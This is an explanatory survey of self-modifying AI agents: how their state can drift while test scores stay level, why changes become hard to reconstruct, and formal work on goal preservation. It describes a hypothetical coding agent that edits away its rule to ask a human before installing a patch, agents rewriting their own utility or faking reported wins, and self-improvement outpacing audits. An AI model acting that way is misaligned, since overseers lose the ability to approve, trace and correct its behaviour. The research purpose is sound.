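# Unconstrained self-modification in AI systems: steady usefulness, growing drift and the difficulty of reconstructing what changed

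## What self-modification, drift and reconstruction mean

An AI system modifies itself when its own activity changes its lasting state. An agent built on a language model does this when it rewrites its standing instructions, edits its long-term notes, builds itself a new tool or alters the parameters of its neural network. Developers want such systems because an agent that learns from its work can improve without waiting for engineers. The worry is that after many small, useful changes, the system may still do its job well while the content that guides its decisions has moved far from what people first approved, and nobody may be able to work out how that happened.

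### A coding agent and its auditor

A hypothetical coding agent maintains a company's software and, over some months, makes 200 changes to itself. Most of them edit its instructions or its memory, and a few adjust its weights. Each change stays if the agent still passes the same suite of tests. After change 200, the agent passes the suite as it did on its first day. Then a security patch arrives while part of the company's monitoring is down. The original agent would have asked a human before installing the patch, but the modified agent installs it at once, and an auditor asks why.

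A change could be in the system's weights, its memory or another part of its harness. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Memory is whatever the agent stores in one session and retrieves in another. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that make it an agent. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes it as the software, configuration and instructions that run a coding agent. *SIA* (2026) treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers "scaffolding". A system's state is everything stored in it that can affect its later behaviour, including its weights and harness.

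A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state, usually of the weights alone, at one moment. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, a checkpoint holds the exact value of every parameter but does not describe the computation that uses them. Similarly, the auditor cannot rerun the agent as it was at change 120 from a checkpoint alone, because the checkpoint does not include the instructions and notes the agent had then.

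Each part of the case has a real counterpart. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports on Hope, an agent that has been rewriting its own harness since February 2026. In 161 days it made 1,085 self-modification commits (recorded changes to a code repository), wrote 94.2% of them itself, and accumulated 227 megabytes of memory files. At that pace, 200 changes take about a month. Changes to weights are rarer. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation by day and looks for an edit to its own weights by night. Over four nights it kept one edit, a small change to a single block of weights. This raised its completion rate on held-out tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%.

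The hypothetical agent is, if anything, better guarded than many real ones. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) calls an update regression-guarded if the system keeps it only when previously successful behaviour has not got worse. It finds no such condition in several well-known methods for agents to write lasting notes to themselves, including Reflexion and ExpeL. The auditor's trouble arises because the suite contained no security patch with missing monitoring data, not because the agent lacked a gate.

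### The self-evolution loop

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent at step $t$ as four kinds of state,

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the weights and other model-side state, $M_t$ for memory and context, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for the workflow that routes tasks. Self-modification is then a loop of five steps.

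1. Act. Given a goal $g_t$ and an observation $o_t$, the agent works and leaves a trace, $\tau_t \sim \pi_{A_t}(\cdot \mid g_t, o_t)$.
2. Get feedback, $f_t = F(\tau_t, g_t, E_t, E_{t+1})$, where $E$ is the world outside the agent (users, files, web pages) before and after the work.
3. Propose a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t = P_\psi(A_t, \tau_t, f_t, E_{t+1})$, with $\psi$ standing for the settings of the update machinery.
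4. Select one candidate or none, $\delta_t^\star \sim \pi^{\text{evo}}_{\psi,t}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t)$. The term $\hat{u}_t$ is an estimate of usefulness; $c_t$ is the evidence that the change is safe and authorised.
5. Commit it, $A_{t+1} = U_\psi(A_t, \delta_t^\star)$, and start the next task from there.

Suppose a user complains that an urgent fix took too long. The agent drafts a note to itself that urgent fixes need no second confirmation. The tests still pass, and the note enters memory, but nobody has approved it as a policy for security patches. Chen and colleagues keep $\hat{u}_t$ and $c_t$ separate because success on a task is evidence that an update is useful but does not give permission to apply the update more widely. Unconstrained self-modification runs the loop on $\hat{u}_t$ alone, so a change stays whenever it is useful, however far the system has already drifted.

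Utility in this sense is a task score. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a single number that rates an agent's performance on a given task. In decision theory, however, a "utility function" is the ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to bring about. An agent's task score can stay level while its utility function changes.

The order of changes also matters, because the proposals at step 3 depend on $A_t$ and each committed change therefore affects which changes the agent considers next. Two agents are unlikely to make the same 200 edits in a different order, since they would no longer be drafting the same edits after they first diverged.

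### How deep a change can reach

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) classifies self-modifications by the deepest target they change. The shallowest target is a local rule, which governs what the system does in a class of situations. The next level consists of the control rules and mechanisms that select or revise local rules. The deepest target is the standard of evaluation, which the system uses to decide whether to keep a revision. Depth in this scheme does not depend on self-knowledge, since a system can alter its own learning mechanism without any internal representation of having done so.

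*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the depths with three variants of a coding agent. One variant, after submitting untested patches, adds a local rule to run the tests first. Another responds to the same failure by changing how it picks past examples for training, so that later versions learn from different material. The most ambitious variant rewrites the procedure that revises those picking rules, replacing an adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates. Koch's scheme would place both the picking rule and the procedure for revising it at the middle depth. The acceptance criteria stay fixed in all three variants, and the agent cannot change them.

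Koch knows of no uncontroversial artificial system that revises its own standard of evaluation. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, relies on selection criteria that its designers set. But Chen and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator and the utility can evolve with the agent, so an uncontroversial example may soon exist.

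The depth of a change determines where an auditor will see its effects. A new local rule shows up in the next task it applies to. A new mechanism may have no immediate effect but shape many later changes, so a test run right after the edit is weak evidence about it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) makes the general argument that a behavioural test certifies the present policy, while long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce later policies. If the evaluation standard also changed, a steady score would not be evidence of steady utility.

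### The working definition

Drift can be internal or behavioural. Internal drift is the distance between the system's present state and its original state, whether or not its behaviour has changed. Behavioural drift is the distance between what the system does now and what the original would have done on the same inputs. The coding agent had drifted in both ways, but its tests covered only inputs on which it still behaved as the original would have.

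Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gives internal drift a simple form. Divide the state into layers, measure how far each has moved between times $t_0$ and $t_1$, and add up the results:

$$D(t_0,t_1) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\big(z^{(\ell)}_{t_0}, z^{(\ell)}_{t_1}\big).$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}$ is the state of layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ is a distance suited to that layer, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's relevance to safety. The five layers are pretraining, later alignment training, the agent's written self-description, its memory, and any changes to weights made during use. Overseers see only a projection of these layers, made up of surface files, logs and behaviour. For Tallam, the governance problem arises when $D$ grows materially faster than the drift visible in that projection. The formula serves more to state the problem than to measure drift, because a rewritten sentence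 and a shifted weight have no common unit and someone has to choose the $\alpha_\ell$.

With these terms the failure has a working definition. It occurs when three conditions hold together:

1. Steady utility: the system's utility stays within a small margin of its starting value.
2. Unlimited drift: nothing in the design limits how far the state may move from the original.
3. Lost path: no one can recover the sequence of changes from the present state and the surviving records.

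Each of these conditions is common and often harmless on its own. Every dependable system has steady utility. An agent with poor records but a tight limit on drift cannot have moved far from what people approved. Hope may rewrite most of its own code, but its repository history and review records preserve much of how it changed. When all three conditions hold, the scores don't reveal a problem, and by the time someone notices it another way, the changes can no longer be reconstructed. Rising utility, as in the household agent of Fan and colleagues, is a slightly easier case, because an observer can at least infer from the gain that something has changed.

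Reconstruction means working out which changes the system made, in what order, and which of them caused a given behaviour. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that when a system's configuration changes during operation, the setting responsible for an output depends on when the output was produced, so operators need a log of the whole trajectory to identify it. But even a complete log establishes only the order of the changes, not which of them caused a behaviour. If the agent condensed forty notes about urgent fixes into one line of advice, the log may record that step without showing which notes most influenced the advice. Chen and colleagues accept that, even with sound logging, summaries and learned representations can be only partly traced to their sources.

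The circumstances in which a change was made can also mislead an auditor about its cause. Treude and Baltes had the coding agent Claude Code review its finished sessions and propose changes to its harness. Of 43 proposals about lint (automated checks of code style), 18 recommended a practice regardless of what had happened in the session, so an auditor would not find their cause there. Rollback, which returns some or all of the state to an earlier version, does not reliably reveal the cause either, because part of a behavioural change can persist after its visible cause is reversed. Tallam calls this hysteresis.

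### Three senses of "unbounded"

Writers on self-modification call drift "unbounded" in senses that are easy to run together.

Drift can mean that a system's distance from its starting point grows without limit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a theoretical example. If an agent's measure of success includes a bonus for the capacity of its models, meaning the range of patterns they can fit, the agent can keep approving edits that raise capacity without fitting its current evidence any worse, and the capacity it can reach has no upper limit.

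Drift can also mean that a system loses all resemblance to the original while its distance from it stays bounded. If the weights are a vector of fixed length $r$, their distance from the original is $r\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. This distance can never exceed $2r$. At a right angle it is about $1.4r$, and the correlation with the original is zero. Similarly, an agent can replace every line of an instruction file of fixed length, but the number of changed lines can't exceed the number of lines in the file.

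"Unconstrained" can also mean that the design sets no limit on how far the system may move, whether or not it has moved far. The household agent is unconstrained in this sense because it keeps any edit that beats the previous night's version on reserved tasks, regardless of distance from the published weights. Its weights barely moved over four nights, though they could end up anywhere over a thousand.

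The working definition uses this last sense. Someone can check it by reading the design, before any drift has happened, whereas no finite run of observations could prove that a distance will grow forever. However, the condition also covers many systems that have hardly drifted. Meeting it shows that a system is exposed to the failure, but showing that the system has actually drifted requires separate evidence.

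### Retraining and goal drift

When developers retrain a model, its weights change and its behaviour may shift, but the model has not modified itself. For Koch, whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on where one draws its boundary. A model that an outside trainer alters is only modified, but a model and the update process it runs can together count as a self-modifying system. The coding agent's boundary includes the model, the harness and whatever process writes its updates. Gao and colleagues add that the updates must draw on the agent's own experience and must persist, and they call learning "passive" when only outside data or schedules trigger it. A nightly training job that engineers run on an agent's logs is a borderline case.

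An agent can also lose its goal within a single conversation. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and found that all of them tended to drift from their instructions under adversarial pressure. In the simulated stock trading of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates such temporary shifts in working memory from committed changes to the scaffold. A new session ordinarily clears the temporary shifts, but if the agent has saved a drifted conversation to long-term memory, the change persists.

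### Four views

One view is that good test performance is enough to justify a change. *Self-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which edits that passed validation raised one model's pass rate from 42.2% to 53.9%. A second view, from the theory of rational agents, is that a sufficiently capable agent will protect its own goals through any rewrite, because a successor with different goals would serve the current ones badly. Wang and colleagues link this view to Omohundro's 2008 work. A third view is that changes should stay within limits set in advance. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* supports this view with a proof that a self-modifying agent keeps certain learning guarantees only if the capacity it can reach is bounded. The last view is that any change is acceptable if people can trace and undo it. *EvoUndo* (2026) makes this condition precise by requiring that each useful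 change have a recovery procedure that works with high enough probability across many possible states of the harness.

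## The view that tested performance is enough

On this view, a system may keep any change to itself as long as its results are at least as good as before. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described an early and precise version with a stricter standard, in which a theoretical machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Later systems replaced the proof with a test, mainly because such proofs were infeasible.

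### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the environment and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for proofs, working from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$ (typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life). The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and it acts when it finds a proof that, at some time $t_1$,

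$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side matters most because continuing to search leaves open every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that waiting for a better one would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and a consistent set of axioms. The proof must also account for all the later self-changes that the rewrite makes possible.

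The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that do exist. For present-day agents, the axioms a proof would need are a more basic obstacle. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that acquires a tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly obvious gain depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make the same point about any learning system that people evaluate through noisy observations. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had found a feasible implementation until capable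 language-model agents arrived.

Schmidhuber's own practical systems had already relied on measurement. His "success-story algorithm" periodically undid self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considered it much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but it is closer to what people now build.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the self-rewriting but drops the proof. Its agents are Python programs wrapped around a frozen language model, so they can edit their own code but not the model's weights. A run begins with one simple agent that has a tool for shell commands and a tool for editing files. The run then repeats the following cycle 80 times.

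1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule: an agent with score $s$ and $c$ children has a chance proportional to $\sigma(10(s-0.5))/(1+c)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve rising smoothly from 0 to 1. Strong agents with few children come up most often, but every agent keeps some chance.
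2. Pick something to improve, often a task drawn at random from those the parent failed. A separate reasoning model reads the log of the failure and proposes a general change.
3. Have the parent implement the proposal in its own code. The result is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

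The last step makes the system more permissive than a rule that keeps only improvements. An agent with a low score can still have descendants, though its chance is lower. The best agent's lineage included two children that did worse than their parents, and a stricter rule would have ended that lineage.

Scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained finer file editing and learned to attempt a task several times and have another model choose among the attempts. The gains also held with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had never used. With that model, the final agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent 19.0%. The absolute scores are now out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that scored 78.3%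 on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3% on Polyglot.

It is less clear that the individual edits were any good. He used the public logs to check whether an edit repaired the failure that had prompted it more often than it repaired the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired their target, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6, though some of that turnover is noise because each agent took the test only once. He then simulated runs in which the average edit had no effect and any improvement came from selection. The best simulated score had a median of 51%, close to the 50% observed. Selection among haphazard changes would therefore be enough to produce the rise. This does not rule out other explanations, and in He's own experiments one small model did repair the failures it saw.

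A defender of testing can accept this, because the approach relies on selection. But it also means that the agent's score can stay nearly level while the set of tasks it gets right changes considerably.

The design also assumes that better coding makes an agent better at improving itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits work on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with identifying a mismatch between the two abilities. There was no sign that higher-scoring parents made better edits. Self-editing did produce working agents more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

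### Hyperagents, Ouroboros and Exo

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure inside the editable program. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts, so it can change how it makes changes. Over five runs, the median score for predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710 on held-out papers, though the starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The score for designing rewards that train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

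More strikingly, the modifying part from those runs also produced better agents for a task it had never worked on, grading mathematical olympiad solutions. The team froze it, and within 50 attempts it raised the score by 0.620, while the original modifying part did not raise it at all. The evolved versions had built themselves performance trackers and a persistent memory. In Koch's terms, the hyperagents had changed a mechanism but could not change the standard of evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve too, but promotes a new evaluator only if it passes a check against ground truth that the evaluators do not control.

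Ouroboros, the harness behind the long-running agent Hope, uses the approach in deployment. With Anthropic's Opus 5, it scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, after an audit removed one success. The best competing entry scored 83.8%, but with a different model. On SWE-bench Pro and GAIA, where Razzhigaev and colleagues ran the harnesses with the same models, Ouroboros performed about as well as the established ones. All these scores come from frozen versions in a separate lineage, with self-modification switched off. They show that a harness developed this way can compete with the best, but they don't measure how well Hope itself works after months of rewriting its own code. A panel of language models, rather than a benchmark, reviews each of Hope's changes, and the recent block rate was 63.5%.

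In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its harness mid-task. The agent can edit nearly everything outside a protected core, which stores the history and controls when a new version takes over. By default, the core checks only that the new code builds. The agent, which can see its own costs and past results, judges whether an edit is an improvement.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of requests involving everyday apps, Exo passed 96.9% of held-out tasks, the same share as the starting agent without self-editing, at 61% lower model cost. Its three runs ended with different harnesses. Two had built broadly reusable tools, and the third had built many narrow ones. But self-editing did not always help. In an online role-playing game where each quest needed different steps, Exo spent $0.28 per quest point, while two ordinary harnesses spent $0.24 and $0.21. A weaker model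 made few edits and did not reuse the tools it had built.

### The case for free change

A defender can point out that nobody understands the original system either. Developers approve a model with billions of weights because of how it performs, so little understanding is lost when an agent drifts from its starting point. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that safety should not be framed only in terms of absolute guarantees or full interpretability, and that a central question is how much trust people are willing to extend. Krentsel and colleagues add that changes to code and prompts are easier to inspect than anything a model learns in its weights. If so, drift in the harness might even make a system easier to understand.

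This view seems right that people can rely on a system without understanding it, but wrong that test results are enough evidence. People also learn about a system by using it for months, even if they cannot explain its weights. After 200 edits, that track record is partly about a different system, and rerunning the tests renews the evidence only for what they cover.

Defenders also argue that any restriction gives up improvements nobody foresaw. The hyperagent experiments offer some support. When the team froze the modifying part in its original form, the median score stayed at 0 on paper review and reached only 0.213 on robot rewards, a substantial loss. But freezing the procedure that makes changes is different from limiting how far the whole system may move from its starting point. None of these experiments set such a limit, so they don't show how much it would reduce performance.

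Supporters of this view also argue that ordinary engineering safeguards contain the failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments with time limits, and its archive recorded every agent's ancestry. Ouroboros has version control, a spending cap the agent cannot raise and a stop command that bypasses the agent. Exo can restore an earlier harness without erasing the record of what went wrong.

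These measures work well against failures that someone notices. A crash triggers a rollback, but an agent can stop asking for confirmation without triggering one. Containment is also harder outside the laboratory. Hope has dealt with about 3,600 people, and restoring its old code cannot recall messages already sent. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than humans can audit them, and that its present safeguards may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

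### What proofs and tests leave open

Requiring a system to prove or test that each change is useful doesn't limit how far it can move from its original design. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only after proving it useful, a far stricter rule than any benchmark. Yet Schmidhuber allows it to replace its axioms, to build itself new hardware, and to adopt a new utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old. In an environment that rewards one simple action repeated forever, it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

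He also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite it can prove will not make things worse. Such a machine could keep making neutral rewrites indefinitely, so that its utility stayed the same while its code became less and less like the original. It also need not keep the proofs, since an accepted rewrite can overwrite almost everything in storage. A machine that never made a mistake by its own standard could therefore meet all three conditions of the working definition: steady utility, unlimited drift and no surviving record of the changes.

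Test results are also noisy. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied the simplest gate, which keeps any candidate that beats the current version on a validation set. Across three benchmarks and two models, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were actually inferior. Some had scored well by chance, and others were overfitted to validation tasks that the loop repeatedly reused.

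Their alternative treats each decision as a bet against the candidate being worse. An evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied up or down after each validation task, and the gate accepts the candidate once the score passes a threshold. The gate spreads the permitted error over the whole run and requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before. The share of inferior updates fell to 2.78%, and the average final gain was higher than with any other gate they tried.

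So a defender of testing has a good answer to the problem of noise, but it doesn't address drift, because the gate compares each candidate with the current version and never with the original. The guarantee also allows small losses. If the tolerance is one percentage point, twenty updates within it could in principle lower performance by nearly twenty points, although nothing like that happened in the experiments.

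Test coverage is the more serious difficulty, because an edit can do damage far from its target, as one of He's experiments shows. A small language model revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong, and its score fell by 19 points on average. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed on form, either running out of space or lacking the required final line. In most cases the model had rewritten all the instructions and lost the original wording of a sentence about length and format. In a second study, He put that sentence where the model could not edit it, and the losses shrank to a point or less, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

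This damage lowered the benchmark score because a missing final line counts as a wrong answer. If the lost sentence had told the agent to consult a human before installing a patch, as in the case of the coding agent and its auditor, the score would not have changed.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the self-modification loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They add that a change made solely to improve benchmark performance might introduce vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour even as it raises the score. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but those agents worked only on coding benchmarks inside a sandbox.

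The natural reply is to add the missing property to the test, as the same paper proposes for safety and transparency. This helps with any property someone has thought of, but it fits awkwardly with the argument from unforeseen improvements. A search broad enough to find those can also produce unforeseen losses, which the test will not cover. Perhaps for this reason, the paper also raises the idea of an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Exo's protected core and Ouroboros's guarded constitution are already steps in that direction, so even the builders most committed to free change keep something fixed.

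## The view that a rational agent keeps its own goals

Some theorists have argued that a capable enough agent doesn't need a protected core to preserve its goals, because it has its own reasons not to change them. Its memory, tools and weights could then all change while its goals, which people most want to keep stable, stayed the same.

### Omohundro's argument

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known form of the argument. It applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal or the system's architecture. Such a system can rewrite its own software, which affects everything it does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm would help it for the rest of its life, but even a subtle change to its goal would do harm for just as long, as judged by the goal it has when it chooses. The system will therefore nearly always rank rewrites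 that change its goal below those that preserve it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. Judged by the old goal, this is worse than losing interest in books, because the changed agent works against that goal.

Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero, in which case the agent does best by overwriting it. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge even when revenge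 leaves it worse off, and let its opponents see this, because a credible threat deters them. Omohundro considers the first two exceptions unlikely to matter much.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were selected at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but none towards survival or acquiring resources, so the case for goal preservation is stronger than the case for most of the other supposed drives. However, the bias only makes goal preservation more likely and doesn't guarantee it. Gallow describes an agent whose sole aim is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want only to press right, and pressing right makes it want only to press left. The agent should press left even though this changes its goal, because it cannot otherwise press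 left at all.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it. But they argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it neglects the means to a goal it currently has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it when it fails to pursue it.

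In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic described Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue but will lose that goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and passes up a necessary means to it. This seems right for any agent that judges tomorrow's outcomes by today's goal, but whether an AI system does that depends on its design.

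### A formal model of self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn this into mathematics. Their agent acts in steps. At each step $t$ it takes an action and receives an observation, and three things describe it:

- a policy $\pi$, which picks an action after any history of actions and observations;
- a belief $\rho$, which gives the probability of each observation after a given history and action;
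- a utility function $u$, which rates each history between 0 and 1.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these ratings, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a unit of utility 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 now, and the total can be at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

To let the agent modify itself, the model splits each action into two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ affects the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that never modifies itself chooses its current policy at every step. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one for that function. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any such change at any step. This overstates what real agents can do, but it strengthens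 the result, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when every change is available will also refrain when fewer are.

What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it evaluates its future. An agent of the kind they call realistic gives an action the value

$$Q(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h_{t+1}) + \gamma\, V_{u_t}^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_{t+1})\,\big],$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the history including the new step and $V$ is the value of everything after it. The superscript on $V$ is the policy that the agent expects to act, and the subscript is the utility function that judges the results. So a realistic agent predicts what its successor would do and judges that by its present utility function. An ignorant agent keeps its present policy in the superscript, which means it overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later actions. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility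 function it will have at that moment.

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets a certain command make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent considers this command the best possible move, because it would then get maximum utility at every later step whether or not it wins. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it expects to keep playing as before whatever it types, so it may run the command, or damage itself some other way, by accident. The realistic agent predicts that a successor with the new function would have no reason to win, so it does not run the command.

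### The theorem and its condition

Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent's restraint is general. Suppose the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic evaluation with the original utility function $u_1$, and neither the belief nor the utility function takes any account of the modifications themselves. Then at every later step

$$Q_1\big(h_t, \pi_t(h_t)\big) = Q_1\big(h_t, \pi_1(h_t)\big).$$

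The agent's current action has the same value, under the original utility function, as the action the original policy $\pi_1$ would have taken, no matter how often the agent has rewritten its policy. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and a candidate successor would act worse than $\pi_1$ after at least one possible observation. The agent's belief assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so choosing that successor would lower the expected value of the current action, and an optimal policy would not choose it. The next policy is therefore also optimal.

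Self-modification is thus harmless if the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility function. Otherwise there is no such guarantee, since a hedonistic or ignorant agent can be optimal by its own evaluation and still rewrite itself into one that performs arbitrarily badly. Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because its evaluation measures exactly that. They show that every optimal policy is safe, even one that breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas earlier work by Hibbard had shown only that a safe optimal policy exists.

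The guarantee has gaps even for an ideal agent. It covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad responses to situations that never arise. It does not stop the agent from tampering with its observations, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened. It also protects the behavior the utility function produces more firmly than the function itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that, for an agent of the realistic type, a successor with a different reward function scores lower if it starts to act differently. The paper also reports simulations in which the agent failed to preserve its reward function.

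The theorem doesn't apply to many actual agent designs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reviews the common ones in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without modelling their consequences, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Off-policy agents, such as those using Q-learning, learn about one policy while following another and don't predict how a modification will affect their later policy. An agent that learns its utility function may learn one that favours being changed.

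Today's self-editing coding agents are probably even further from the rational agent this view describes. The loop that selects their edits doesn't require an agent to predict how its edited version will act, and He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that their foresight is poor.

### Agents that fall slightly short

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep this model but replace its perfect agent with four imperfect ones.

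- An *ε-optimizer* makes slightly poor choices, so that its expected total utility is up to $\epsilon$ below the best achievable.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that is off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but its belief gives probabilities that are off by up to $\epsilon$.
- An *ε-impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but with a discount factor that is too low.

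The table gives the most that each agent can lose. The loss at step $t$ is the expected utility the agent forgoes from that step on, discounted from step $t$. The examples use $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a correct discount factor of 0.99, so no agent can lose more than 100.

| Agent | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 100 |
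| ε-misaligned | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 2 |
| ε-ignorant | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 99.5 |
| ε-impatient | depends on both discount factors | about 42, if the agent uses 0.98 |

Only the ε-optimizer's loss grows with time. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function chooses a successor that is optimal by that same function, so its hundredth version is no more wrong than its first. The same is true of an agent with a wrong belief or a wrong discount factor. An ε-optimizer makes slightly suboptimal choices, including its choice of successor, and that successor need not be an ε-optimizer itself.

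A constant loss can still be large. Tětek and colleagues construct a world in which a single bad observation ends all reward. One action is safe and another carries a 2% risk at each step, but the ignorant agent believes that both carry 1%. It may therefore take the risky action every time and lose about two thirds of the achievable utility. Self-modification doesn't make this agent any worse, but its loss is already large without it.

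### Where the exponent comes from

Suppose that by step $t$ the agent has turned into a version that forgoes $\delta$ in future utility. Seen from step 1, a loss that far away counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The original agent was an ε-optimizer, so its expected loss as seen from step 1 cannot exceed $\epsilon$:

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

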